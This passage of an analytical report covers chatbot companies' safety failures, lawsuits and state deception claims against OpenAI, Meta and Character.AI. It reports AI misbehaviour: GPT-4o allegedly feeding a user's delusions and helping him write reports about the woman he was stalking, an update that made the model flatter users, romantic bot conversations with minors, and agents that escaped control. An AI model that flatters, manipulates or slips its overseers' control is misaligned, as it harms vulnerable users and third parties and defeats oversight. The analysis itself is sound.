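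Corley did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The chats should help outsiders judge the June 2025 decision if they include those from the first account and are clearly dated. Anything Van Rootselaar wrote after the ban can't show what the reviewers should have noticed before it, but it could support the claim that ChatGPT itself was defective.

### A stalking victim asks OpenAI for help

On 28 August 2025, OpenAI told a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur that it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company replied the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would consider no more appeals. The next day, it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised for any inconvenience.

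The man's former girlfriend knows about these emails because he blind-copied her on his correspondence with OpenAI. She sued anonymously in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), quotes the emails and alleges that GPT-4o had persuaded him that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. It says that after she left him, GPT-4o helped him write dozens of reports about her in clinical language, including one that scored her integrity at 26% and his at 96%. She says he sent material like this to her family, friends and business contacts.

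Days after getting his account back, he sent OpenAI's trust and safety team a link to one of the reports, which had her full name in the title. The team replied with advice about logging in. He then wrote that he needed help in "a matter of life or death" and that he was producing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them.

On 13 November, Doe reported him to OpenAI by name and email address. She said that he was stalking her, that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, and that he had sent its reports to people she knew. She asked for a permanent ban and offered to provide documents. OpenAI replied from its support address the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling" and saying it was carefully reviewing the information. She alleges that she heard nothing more.

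Over the following weeks, he left her threatening voicemails and sent a text asking who was going to kill her. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies over bomb threats and an alleged armed assault. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but in April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental-health facility in time.

The day after Doe sued, OpenAI said it had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). This suggests that her alleged stalker still had at least one working account almost five months after she asked for a ban, which supports part of her story. It doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI investigated her report.

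Her lawyers' account of the reinstatement is less well supported. They first allege that a human reviewer restored the user's account even though it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Later they say that Doe learned of those titles from a screenshot the user sent around 25 September, four weeks after the reinstatement, and they cite the titles as evidence that he was getting worse. The conversations may have existed in August, but Doe doesn't have his chat logs, and the emails her lawyers quote don't establish what the reviewer saw. Bloomberg Law repeated the lawyers' first version.

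One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a dangerous object, such as a car, to a person they know is likely to misuse it. The reinstatement is therefore important to her case. Her report may be even more useful, because in it she told OpenAI who the man was and whom he was harassing.

### What the "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag shows

In a footnote, Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI has never publicly disclosed a classifier for "Mass Casualty Weapons". They argue that the classifier's existence "strongly suggests" that such content is a widespread problem on ChatGPT.

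If the email is genuine, it shows that OpenAI used this category to enforce its policies and thought it serious enough to close an account immediately. It doesn't show how often people ask ChatGPT about such weapons, because companies build detectors for rare dangers as well as common ones. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o for help with biological weapons, so it presumably also looked for such requests from users. To estimate how common they are, Doe would need the number of flags and the share that reviewers confirmed.

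The email doesn't prove that a dedicated classifier existed. "Mass Casualty Weapons" could be a policy category that OpenAI applies using several automated systems and human reviewers.

The flag does not prove that the man was trying to make a weapon. His supposed research was full of material about suffocation and the airways, which an automated system might mistake for questions about chemical weapons. Doe's lawyers argue that the later bomb-threat charges confirmed the flag, but a person can make a bomb threat without asking a chatbot about weapons. Even if OpenAI was right that the weapons flag was a mistake, it may have been wrong to restore the account without considering the man's other behaviour.

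### Why a company can't report every flag

After an automated system flags a user, a company has to decide whether a person should read the conversations, whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. If the flag is wrong, a review wastes some time and takes away some of the user's privacy, a ban deprives them of a useful service, and a police referral could send armed officers to the home of someone who was only writing fiction.

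A ban differs from a referral in more than severity. It stops a dangerous person from using ChatGPT, at least until they open another account, but does nothing about their plans. It also prevents the company from seeing what else they might have written there.

As with detecting suicidal users, rarity makes these decisions harder. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 500 of them are planning serious violence. The numbers below are invented to show how each step changes the odds:

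| Step | People planning violence | Other people | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 499,999,500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The classifier catches 90% of the first group and wrongly flags 0.1% of the second | 450 | About 500,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Human reviewers keep 90% of the first group and clear 99% of the second | 405 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 13 |
| The company refers only users who name a target and a time: 20% of the first group and 1% of the second | 81 | About 50 | About 3 in 5 |

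The classifier in this example classifies 99.9% of harmless users correctly, yet more than 99.9% of its flags are false alarms. Human review helps a lot, but the police would still receive about 12 mistaken reports for every correct one. The strict final rule makes most referrals correct, but it also leaves out 324 of the 405 people planning violence whom the reviewers had picked out.

These numbers support OpenAI's decision not to send every flag to the police, but they are a weaker defence of how it handled Van Rootselaar. By the time staff debated referring her to the police, they had read her conversations, and some reportedly thought the danger was real. On that evidence, she was much more likely to be dangerous than the average flagged user. Doe's report came from a named person who said the user was stalking her, so it didn't depend on a classifier.

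### Privacy and the case for reporting

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. If they expect the company to call the police, some will stop discussing violent thoughts, including people the chatbot might have persuaded to get help. Police visits can also do harm. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The risk of harm is greater in countries where the police might use a referral to punish dissent.

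Some users already object to human review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two of them filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations. A company that searches more widely for violent users will have to read more conversations from other users too.

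The best argument for reporting a user to the police is that the company may be the only one that knows about the danger. Banning the user doesn't warn potential victims, who can't take precautions against a threat they don't know about. Reviewers debating a referral have also read the user's messages by then, so the user has already lost much of their privacy. The police can look into a report without arresting anyone, though a visit might still frighten the family.

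Even if the Stored Communications Act's privacy rules cover ChatGPT, they allow companies to disclose messages voluntarily in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. That exception would be harder to use for someone who seems dangerous but has no immediate plan. OpenAI's old threshold also excluded such cases.

The case for referring a user to the police is strongest when reviewers have read the conversations and have specific reasons to fear for someone's safety, even if the user hasn't mentioned a date. Referring users on that basis would still produce false alarms, so it would work better if the police sent people trained in mental health. It would also be easier to defend if the company published how many referrals it made and how many were mistaken.

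### How OpenAI changed its referral rules

In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible". The company can now identify a possible risk of imminent violence even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

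This admission hurts OpenAI because it shows that a workable rule could have led to a call to the police. But it doesn't prove that the old rule was unreasonable at the time, and O'Leary knew about the shooting when she wrote the admission.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the attack. If so, OpenAI might have had time to review accounts it had banned under the old criteria, but she did not say whether it did. Changes made before the attack would also be easier for plaintiffs to use in court, because the rule that generally stops them from using later safety improvements to prove fault applies only to changes made after the injury.

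O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the scores at which automated systems flag violence. These measures address some of the failures at Tumbler Ridge, but she promised no independent check on whether they work. Six weeks after her letter, OpenAI was still suspending the accounts of the man Doe had reported in November.

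## Did the companies' public assurances match their internal practice?

Meta told the public that it trained its chatbots to avoid replies unsuitable for younger users, while instructing graders in an internal rulebook to accept romantic conversations with children. None of the other companies' assurances conflicts as clearly with the internal information now public. OpenAI kept some specific promises and fell short of others. Ten states have sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety, and they rely mostly on public evidence. Too little of Character.AI's internal record is public to judge most of its promises.

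### What the companies promised

When Meta launched its AI characters on 27 September 2023, it said it was training its models on safety guidelines, and that this made them less likely to give replies that were harmful or inappropriate for all ages on its apps. On 31 January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about the sexual exploitation of children online. He said Meta's job was to build industry-leading tools to find and remove harmful content and to empower parents. He was talking about social media, but that same month Meta's child-safety staff were objecting to romantic chatbots.

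In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's bots would engage in sexual roleplay with minors. Meta dismissed the paper's tests as contrived and said sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's replies to users under 18 over 30 days. At that rate, if teenagers received 100 million replies in a month, 20,000 would be sexual.

Character.AI's most visible assurance was its age rating. Apple's App Store rated the app for ages 12 and up until the summer of 2024, when the rating rose to 17 and up. A notice in each chat told users that everything the characters said was made up. In October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued, the company said that its rules banned graphic descriptions of sex and the promotion of suicide, and that it had recently added a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. The company said it had introduced its new safety measures in the previous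 six months, so the pop-up came after Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024.

OpenAI gave more assurances than the other two companies, and more specific ones. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release, with help from outside experts, and had spent more than six months testing GPT-4. He said users had to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but admitted that people got around this. He also said OpenAI tried not to design its systems to maximise engagement, and that computing power was so scarce that the company would be better off if people used its products less.

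In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta and four other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed that their own staff and outside experts would test new systems before release for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, and for wider effects on society. The commitments set no minimum length for this testing. They also included a general pledge to protect children. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said it had evaluated the model in line with these commitments.

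OpenAI also announced in July 2023 that, over the next four years, it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to learn how to control future AI systems. In August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued, it said its reviewers could ban users who were planning to hurt other people, and might refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

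### Promise against practice

In the table, "contradicted" means a company's own document conflicts with the assurance. An anonymous account can support "partly contradicted" at most, and an allegation alone leaves the question open. Some ratings are debatable, especially where the assurance was vague.

| Assurance and date | Internal or later fact and date | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
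| Meta, September 2023: training makes replies inappropriate for all ages less likely | Rulebook accepted "romantic or sensual" talk with children until August 2025 | Authenticated document | Contradicted |
| Meta, January 2024: its job includes building tools that empower parents | March 2024: staff wrote that managers had refused a control to turn AI features off | Company messages quoted by the state | Partly contradicted |
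| Meta, April 2025: 0.02% of AI replies to minors were sexual | Bots broke content policies up to 67% of the time in internal tests | Expert testimony | Cannot be judged |
| Meta, October 2025: parents will be able to turn AI characters off | January 2026: Meta removed the characters for all teenagers until it had a new version | Public action | Consistent |
| Character.AI, until summer 2024: suitable from age 12 | 2023–24: sexual conversations with a 14-year-old | Chats filed by his mother | Partly contradicted |
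| Character.AI, October 2024: rules ban promoting suicide | March 2025: a user reported that a chatbot had urged suicide | Allegation quoting a message to the company | Cannot be judged |
| Character.AI, October 2025: no open-ended chats for minors after 25 November | October 2026: attorneys general called the restrictions incomplete | States' assessment | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI, May and July 2023: outside experts test new systems before release | March 2024: outside testers started on GPT-4o about ten weeks before launch | OpenAI's published account | Consistent |
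| OpenAI, May 2023: it tries not to maximise engagement | April 2025: an update rewarded replies that users liked, which made the model flatter them | OpenAI's published account | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of its secured computing for controlling future AI | The team received 1% to 2%, researchers said, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | Anonymous accounts; the dissolution is public | Partly contradicted |
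| OpenAI, May 2024: GPT-4o posed no more than a medium severe risk | Sources said testing was unfinished; a later test scored higher, which OpenAI blamed on a flaw | Anonymous accounts, partly confirmed | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI, July 2024: more time for testing in future | April 2025: testers said they were getting days | Anonymous accounts | Partly contradicted |
| OpenAI, August 2024: GPT-4o got a perfect score for avoiding unsafe self-harm answers | 2025: it scored 73.5% on a test with several rounds of conversation | OpenAI's results, as quoted by the Raines' lawyers | Partly contradicted |
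| OpenAI, August 2025: it may refer imminent threats to the police | June 2025: staff banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter but found no imminent plan and made no referral | OpenAI's letter to a minister | Consistent |
| OpenAI, September 2025: parental controls within a month | OpenAI introduced them at the end of that month | Public action | Consistent |

Meta's two statistics can both be true. Testers try to provoke failures, so a model can fail most of a hard test and still rarely produce sexual content in ordinary use. To check the 0.02% figure, an outsider would need to know how Meta defined sexual content and whether it counted romantic roleplay, which its own graders had been rating acceptable.

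If the chats Garcia filed are genuine, Character.AI's age rating was inaccurate about what the app could do. The chats don't show that anyone at the company knew this when it described the app to Apple, and the passages that might show it are redacted.

OpenAI kept its White House commitment on GPT-4o, as far as the public record shows. Its outside testers started before the launch, and the commitment did not require them to finish every test or to look for emotional dependence. The dispute over the rushed final week is therefore about whether the testing was good enough, and the commitment did not define what good enough testing was.

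OpenAI's practice also matched its statement about police referrals, but this case is more troubling. OpenAI published the statement two months after staff had decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and it fairly described the rule they had applied. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI would call the police about a user who frightened its own reviewers, although the words "may" and "imminent" allowed it not to.

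Altman's remark about engagement is hard to test because OpenAI's internal product goals are not public. The thumbs-up signal in the April 2025 update measured whether people approved of a reply, not how long they used the product. Altman was also describing the company's aims in 2023, so a later change would not make his statement false at the time.

### How a court decides whether an assurance is deceptive

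Florida's consumer law is typical. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the test that Florida courts use. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The test is about the impression a statement leaves, so even a literally true statement can be deceptive.

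A court first separates specific claims from vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. Nobody can prove or disprove that a product is wonderful, and reasonable people discount such talk. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" are both close to puffery, although Florida lists the first among the company's deceptions. A claim that OpenAI will devote 20% of its computing power to a problem is specific enough to check.

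The legal importance of what a company knew varies by state. New Mexico's law covers false or misleading statements that a company makes knowingly. In Florida, an honest mistake can still be deceptive, but the state can collect civil penalties only for wilful violations, meaning those where the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The maximum is $10,000 per violation. Internal documents are therefore most useful in Florida for increasing the penalty.

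A true statement can also mislead by omission. Florida's lawyers complain that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business include no warning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI puts such a warning on the chat page, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

The state's lawyers also quote OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes, to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. The report helps OpenAI too, because a company that publishes a risk isn't concealing it. But few parents read technical reports, so the disclosure may do little to correct an advertisement aimed at them.

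Finally, the claim has to matter to the people who hear it. A parent deciding whether a child can use a chatbot cares whether it will discuss suicide methods, but probably never heard about the 20% pledge. Breaking that pledge could therefore be a serious failure and still make a weak consumer case.

### The test applied to two assurances

Meta said in 2023 that it trained its models on safety guidelines and that this led to fewer replies inappropriate for all ages. That claim can be checked against the rulebook, which is the kind of guideline Meta was describing and which included instructions for graders to accept romantic conversations with children. Meta's statement left this out. The omission looks serious because most parents would care about such conversations, and a parent who read the statement would assume that the guidelines prohibited them.

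Meta's best defense is that its 2023 statement may have been accurate when it was made, since Reuters did not report when the passages on children entered the rulebook. A state would then have to argue that Meta misled people by leaving the statement uncorrected after the rules changed. Meta could also point out that it promised only to make bad replies "less likely", and that the rulebook did bar descriptions of sexual acts. To show what Meta knew, the state could cite the recorded approvals from Meta's legal and policy staff, and emails showing that its head of child safety was worried by January 2024. Based on the public evidence, this looks like a good deception case, though no court has ruled on it.

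OpenAI's advertising to parents is harder to judge. Florida's lawyers reproduce a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI claims that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default. Although "helps" is a hedge, "by default" is a factual claim that the protection works without parents having to do anything.

Part of that was true by 2026, because OpenAI had started using software to predict which users were under 18 and gave those users a more restricted version. Florida's lawyers allege that the free version of ChatGPT had no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". That is hard to reconcile with the age prediction OpenAI had introduced five months earlier, unless the lawyers mean only a check that requires proof of age. Their claim about alerts is better supported, since parents receive alerts only if they have linked their account to their child's.

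The state's best evidence that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers is a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers. According to the complaint, ChatGPT typically gave a short warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It also wrote three suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl. But the group published its results in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls or age prediction, so the test can't show that a claim about the 2026 product was false.

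The omission may be the stronger part of Florida's case. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so it knew of a limit that would matter a great deal to the parents it was addressing. A court's ruling would probably depend on how much OpenAI had fixed by the time of the advertisement. New tests of long conversations and the error rate of the age-prediction software would show that better than emails from 2024.

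### From a warning letter to lawsuits

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and nine other companies about chatbots that behaved sexually with children, citing Meta's leaked rulebook. According to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2025), Meta had authorised its assistants to flirt and roleplay romantically with children "as young as eight". That claim merges two entries in the rulebook. The rule on romance gave no age, and the eight-year-old appeared in a separate entry about describing a child's body.

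California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at first spoke favorably of OpenAI. In September 2025, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by the company's response to the Raine lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and put children at great risk (Fortune, 2026). Florida law can hold officers individually liable if they directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices (The Innovation Attorney, *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*).

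In its deception claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely assured people that ChatGPT was safe, could reliably carry out complex tasks and had gone through adequate safety testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, and that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having human qualities when it says "I" and uses emotional language. The allegation about testing relies on the disputed account of GPT-4o's one-week evaluation.

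Florida could win without proving that any statement was false, because it also alleges unfair practices. For that claim, it must show that ChatGPT causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the product's benefits. Other claims rest on negligence and the collection of data from children under 13. On 28 September, the state asked the court for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the request as still under consideration. Florida prosecutors are separately conducting a criminal investigation, which they opened after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the Florida State University shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

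Within two weeks of Florida's suit, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). New York leads the group, which served a subpoena on 12 June. The subpoena could give the states internal documents, though an investigation is not an accusation.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states treat several of OpenAI's public commitments as a façade, including its nonprofit origins, the 20% pledge and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings of its app. They also allege that it created a public nuisance (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). They are seeking penalties and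 court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless it can ensure that such models share human values, though this demand has little to do with what OpenAI told parents.

The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are roughly one set of allegations filed eight times. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, had recommended hiring an outside law firm on a contingency fee for the OpenAI investigation and any lawsuit that followed. A firm hired this way is normally paid according to what it recovers, which gives its lawyers a reason to ask for a lot of money. States often use this arrangement when they take on large companies.

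Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October in Collin County. The state alleges deceptive trade practices and violations of a Texas law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models.

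The politics around these lawsuits call for some caution. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with the support of Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Seven of the eight states that sued together have Republican attorneys general. This doesn't make the allegations false, and the 44 officials who signed the 2025 letter came from both parties.

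### What the complaints are based on

In its complaint, Florida alleges OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief". The footnotes cite OpenAI's web pages, news articles, academic studies and complaints by other plaintiffs. The state's lawyers quote some internal material, but only second-hand, from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article about Altman and from testimony and exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. Uthmeier's statement that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings therefore doesn't rest on documents his office obtained from the company.

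The most useful of these second-hand items concerns a safety review in 2023. According to the complaint, Altman said that OpenAI's lawyers had advised that a new model didn't need one. When asked about this, the company's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". This is probably the episode that Mira Murati described under oath, although Florida's lawyers write that Altman was speaking to OpenAI's president rather than to her. If the general counsel's message is authentic, it supports her account, but it doesn't show that OpenAI told the public anything false about the review.

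Several studies in the complaint are about AI companions or chatbots in general. They may help Florida prove that such products can harm teenagers, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT were untrue.

The Texas lawsuit adds less independent support than it might seem to, because it shares wording with the other state's lawsuit. Both states allege that OpenAI owes its rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", and the surrounding sentences are nearly identical.

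The California complaint of November 2026 is different because it draws on the state's own investigation. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental AI agents under strict control, but repeatedly lost control of them. They say OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that this happened more than 80 times. The complaint concerns cyberattacks by agents, not harm to ChatGPT users, so it isn't evidence about OpenAI's promises to parents.

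The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena mostly with public information and blog posts, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If OpenAI answers the 42 states the same way, the states may learn little about its internal decisions until a court orders the company to hand over more.

The eight states rely heavily on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own admissions, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Whistleblowers can show that the company received warnings. To prove that a particular assurance from OpenAI was misleading, the states would also need evidence from around the same time about the risk it described.

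### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told reporters that its age-specific protections were "industry-leading" and that many other AI products lacked them. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features it introduced in August 2026. It also conceded that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of an article from the newsletter Platformer.

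OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are a fair answer to the suggestion that ChatGPT mainly serves teenagers as a companion, but they don't adequately answer the families' complaints. The average could be that low even if a small number of teenagers spend hours a day confiding in ChatGPT, and the people at greatest risk from safeguards that weaken over a long conversation would be among them.

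OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted AI rules that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is a reasonable position, since a teenager who can't use ChatGPT may turn to a less careful chatbot, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI told the truth about its own product.

Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. Both arguments are stronger against the families' suits than against a deception claim. A state that challenges an advertisement is objecting to OpenAI's own commercial speech, which gets less protection when it misleads, and causation matters less in such a case.

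### Meta's multistate settlement

Reporters covering the suits against OpenAI have pointed to two recent cases against Meta. One is New Mexico's $942 million judgment. The other is an August 2026 settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state.

Reports differ on the size of the settlement. Levy reported that the Associated Press called it an $18 billion settlement, while Platformer wrote that Meta could pay "up to" $18 billion. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives $16.7 billion, citing CNBC. The figures would be consistent if $16.7 billion were the firm amount and the rest depended on later events, but these reports don't establish that. "Up to $18 billion" is the safest description until someone checks the payment terms in the agreement.

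The settlement shows what a large group of states can obtain from a technology company. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, and soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. The settlement is much less useful as a legal guide to the chatbot cases, because the states' claims were about addictive design on social media and the settlement did not decide whether Meta's assurances were deceptive. The states suing OpenAI also start with less evidence. New Mexico had Meta's internal messages before its trial began, whereas Florida's lawyers were still quoting OpenAI's internal messages from magazines.

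## Do the documents show deception, sincere misjudgment or disorder?

The documents now public don't settle why the chatbot companies' private warnings differed from their public assurances. Executives may have misled people, misjudged the risk, or not known what their staff knew. A jury has answered this question only about Meta's social platforms. MLex reported that in March 2026, New Mexico jurors found that Meta had wilfully engaged in deceptive or unfair practices. They counted 37,500 violations, then doubled the total because they also found that Meta had wilfully committed "unconscionable" practices, meaning it took unfair advantage of children.

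The best remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Large penalties may deter executives from lying, but they do less to prevent sincere misjudgments of risk, where outside review would be more useful. If nobody at the company knew all the relevant facts, the company may mainly need someone with the authority to check public statements against test results.

### Three explanations

The argument for deception is that someone with power over the product received a warning and believed it, yet the company kept reassuring the public. Meta's case fits this most closely, because its rulebook, with recorded approval from its lawyers and chief ethicist, contradicted its public assurance about safety training. A company that expects to lose users if it warns them honestly has a motive to stay quiet. The lack of a message ordering staff to lie is weak evidence against deception, because people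 who plan to deceive have good reason not to put their plans in writing.

If the misjudgment was sincere, leaders heard the warning but thought it weak, or thought the product's benefits outweighed the danger. In a deposition that New Mexico's jury watched, Mark Zuckerberg discussed cosmetic filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He said he cared about not restricting how people express themselves, and that the examples of harm he had seen were not "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*. The 2024 meeting summary about chatbots attributed a similar view to him before New Mexico had asked for chatbot records, which makes it less likely that he invented the view for the lawsuit.

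A sincere judgment can still be biased. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem respectable. In an experiment described in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), volunteers took the role of plaintiff or defendant, read the same papers from a real injury case, and guessed what the judge had awarded. Those playing the plaintiff guessed higher, even though accurate guesses earned money. The gap was much smaller when people learned their role only after reading the papers. An executive who reads every safety report already knowing what a delay would cost is like the volunteers who knew their role from the start, and may demand far better evidence of harm than of benefit without noticing the double standard.

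The case for disorder is that the organisation held no single view. Safety staff, product staff and spokespeople each told the truth as they knew it, and nobody compared what they said. Diane Vaughan explained the 1986 space shuttle disaster in a similar way in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers and managers gradually came to treat damage to the rocket's seals as normal, and that the way NASA divided up information kept senior people from seeing how serious it was. OpenAI's handling of Jane Doe's alleged stalker, whose account it banned and then restored a day later, fits this pattern if her allegations are right.

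Disorder is a weak excuse, since leaders decide how their company is organised. It can also be convenient, because a spokesperson who never sees the test results can keep giving sincere assurances. It becomes deception if the spokesperson learns that an assurance is false and repeats it anyway.

### What evidence would tell them apart

| Question | Deception | Sincere misjudgment | Disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
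| Who knew what, and when? | The person who approved the assurance already knew it was misleading | That person knew of the warning but doubted it | The warning never reached that person |
| Did anyone answer the warning? | Leaders accepted it privately, or told staff to stop writing about it | Leaders gave reasons or asked for better evidence | It went to a team that couldn't act on it |
| Did the company avoid measuring the harm? | It stopped or redirected research because of what it might find | It measured the harm but set a high bar for acting | No team had the job of measuring it |

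In April 2019, Meta's vice president of research emailed Zuckerberg to propose spending on users' well-being, citing growing evidence that "the average net effect of [Facebook] on people's well-being is slightly negative". The Washington State Attorney General's Office, which has sued Meta with other states, says the company's leaders declined to fund the proposal and repeatedly refused similar requests over several years.

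If the states quote the email fairly, disorder is a poor explanation for that episode, because the warning went straight to the chief executive. Choosing between deception and misjudgment is harder. A leader could reasonably think a slightly negative average effect was tolerable in a product that people value. But an average can hide serious harm to a small group, and someone who wanted to know would have asked whether it did. The reasons Meta's leaders gave for refusing the money would be more informative than the warning.

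Testimony has a similar limit, because an employee can testify that nobody acted on a warning but usually can't know what the chief executive thought of it. In August 2026, a Meta whistleblower told a federal jury in California that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first while publicly praising Meta's practices, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reported that Meta called its safety practices best-in-class.

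A company can also avoid measuring a harm by measuring something easier. Meta publishes regular reports on how much content breaks its rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that these reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how often users encounter them. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users or correct Meta's misrepresentations. Meta's claim that only 0.02% of its AI's replies to minors were sexual may have the same flaw, because a detector that misses most sexual replies would also produce a low figure.

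### What one alarming memo is worth

Lawyers quote the worst papers they can find, and they have many to choose from. One document in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta has a serial number above 1.39 million, which suggests that the company has handed over well over a million pages in that case. In an organisation that size, somebody will have written something alarming about almost any product. Some of these people will be right, while others will be mistaken or exaggerating to get a bigger budget.

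In an invented example, 100 firms deceived the public and 100 were honest, including firms that misjudged the risk or were in disorder. With no other information, the chance that any one of these firms was deceiving is 50%. If a warning memo turns up in 90 of the deceiving firms and 60 of the honest ones, then 90 of the 150 firms with a memo were deceiving. Finding a memo therefore raises the chance of deception only to 60%.

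An executive's message admitting that an assurance they approved is false would be much stronger evidence. If such a message turned up in 30 of the deceiving firms and two of the honest ones, where it was perhaps a bad joke, finding one would raise the chance of deception to 94%, even though most deceiving firms never produce one. A document's weight depends on how rarely an honest firm would produce it, not on how shocking it sounds.

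| What turns up | Deceiving firms, out of 100 | Honest firms, out of 100 | Chance that the firm deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning memo | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| An admission that an assurance is false | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| No warning memo, after a complete search | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| A warning memo, if deceiving firms hide half of theirs | 45 | 60 | 43% |

Five independent memos, each as informative as the first, would raise the chance of deception to 88%. Five emails from the same office argument would raise it less, because they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

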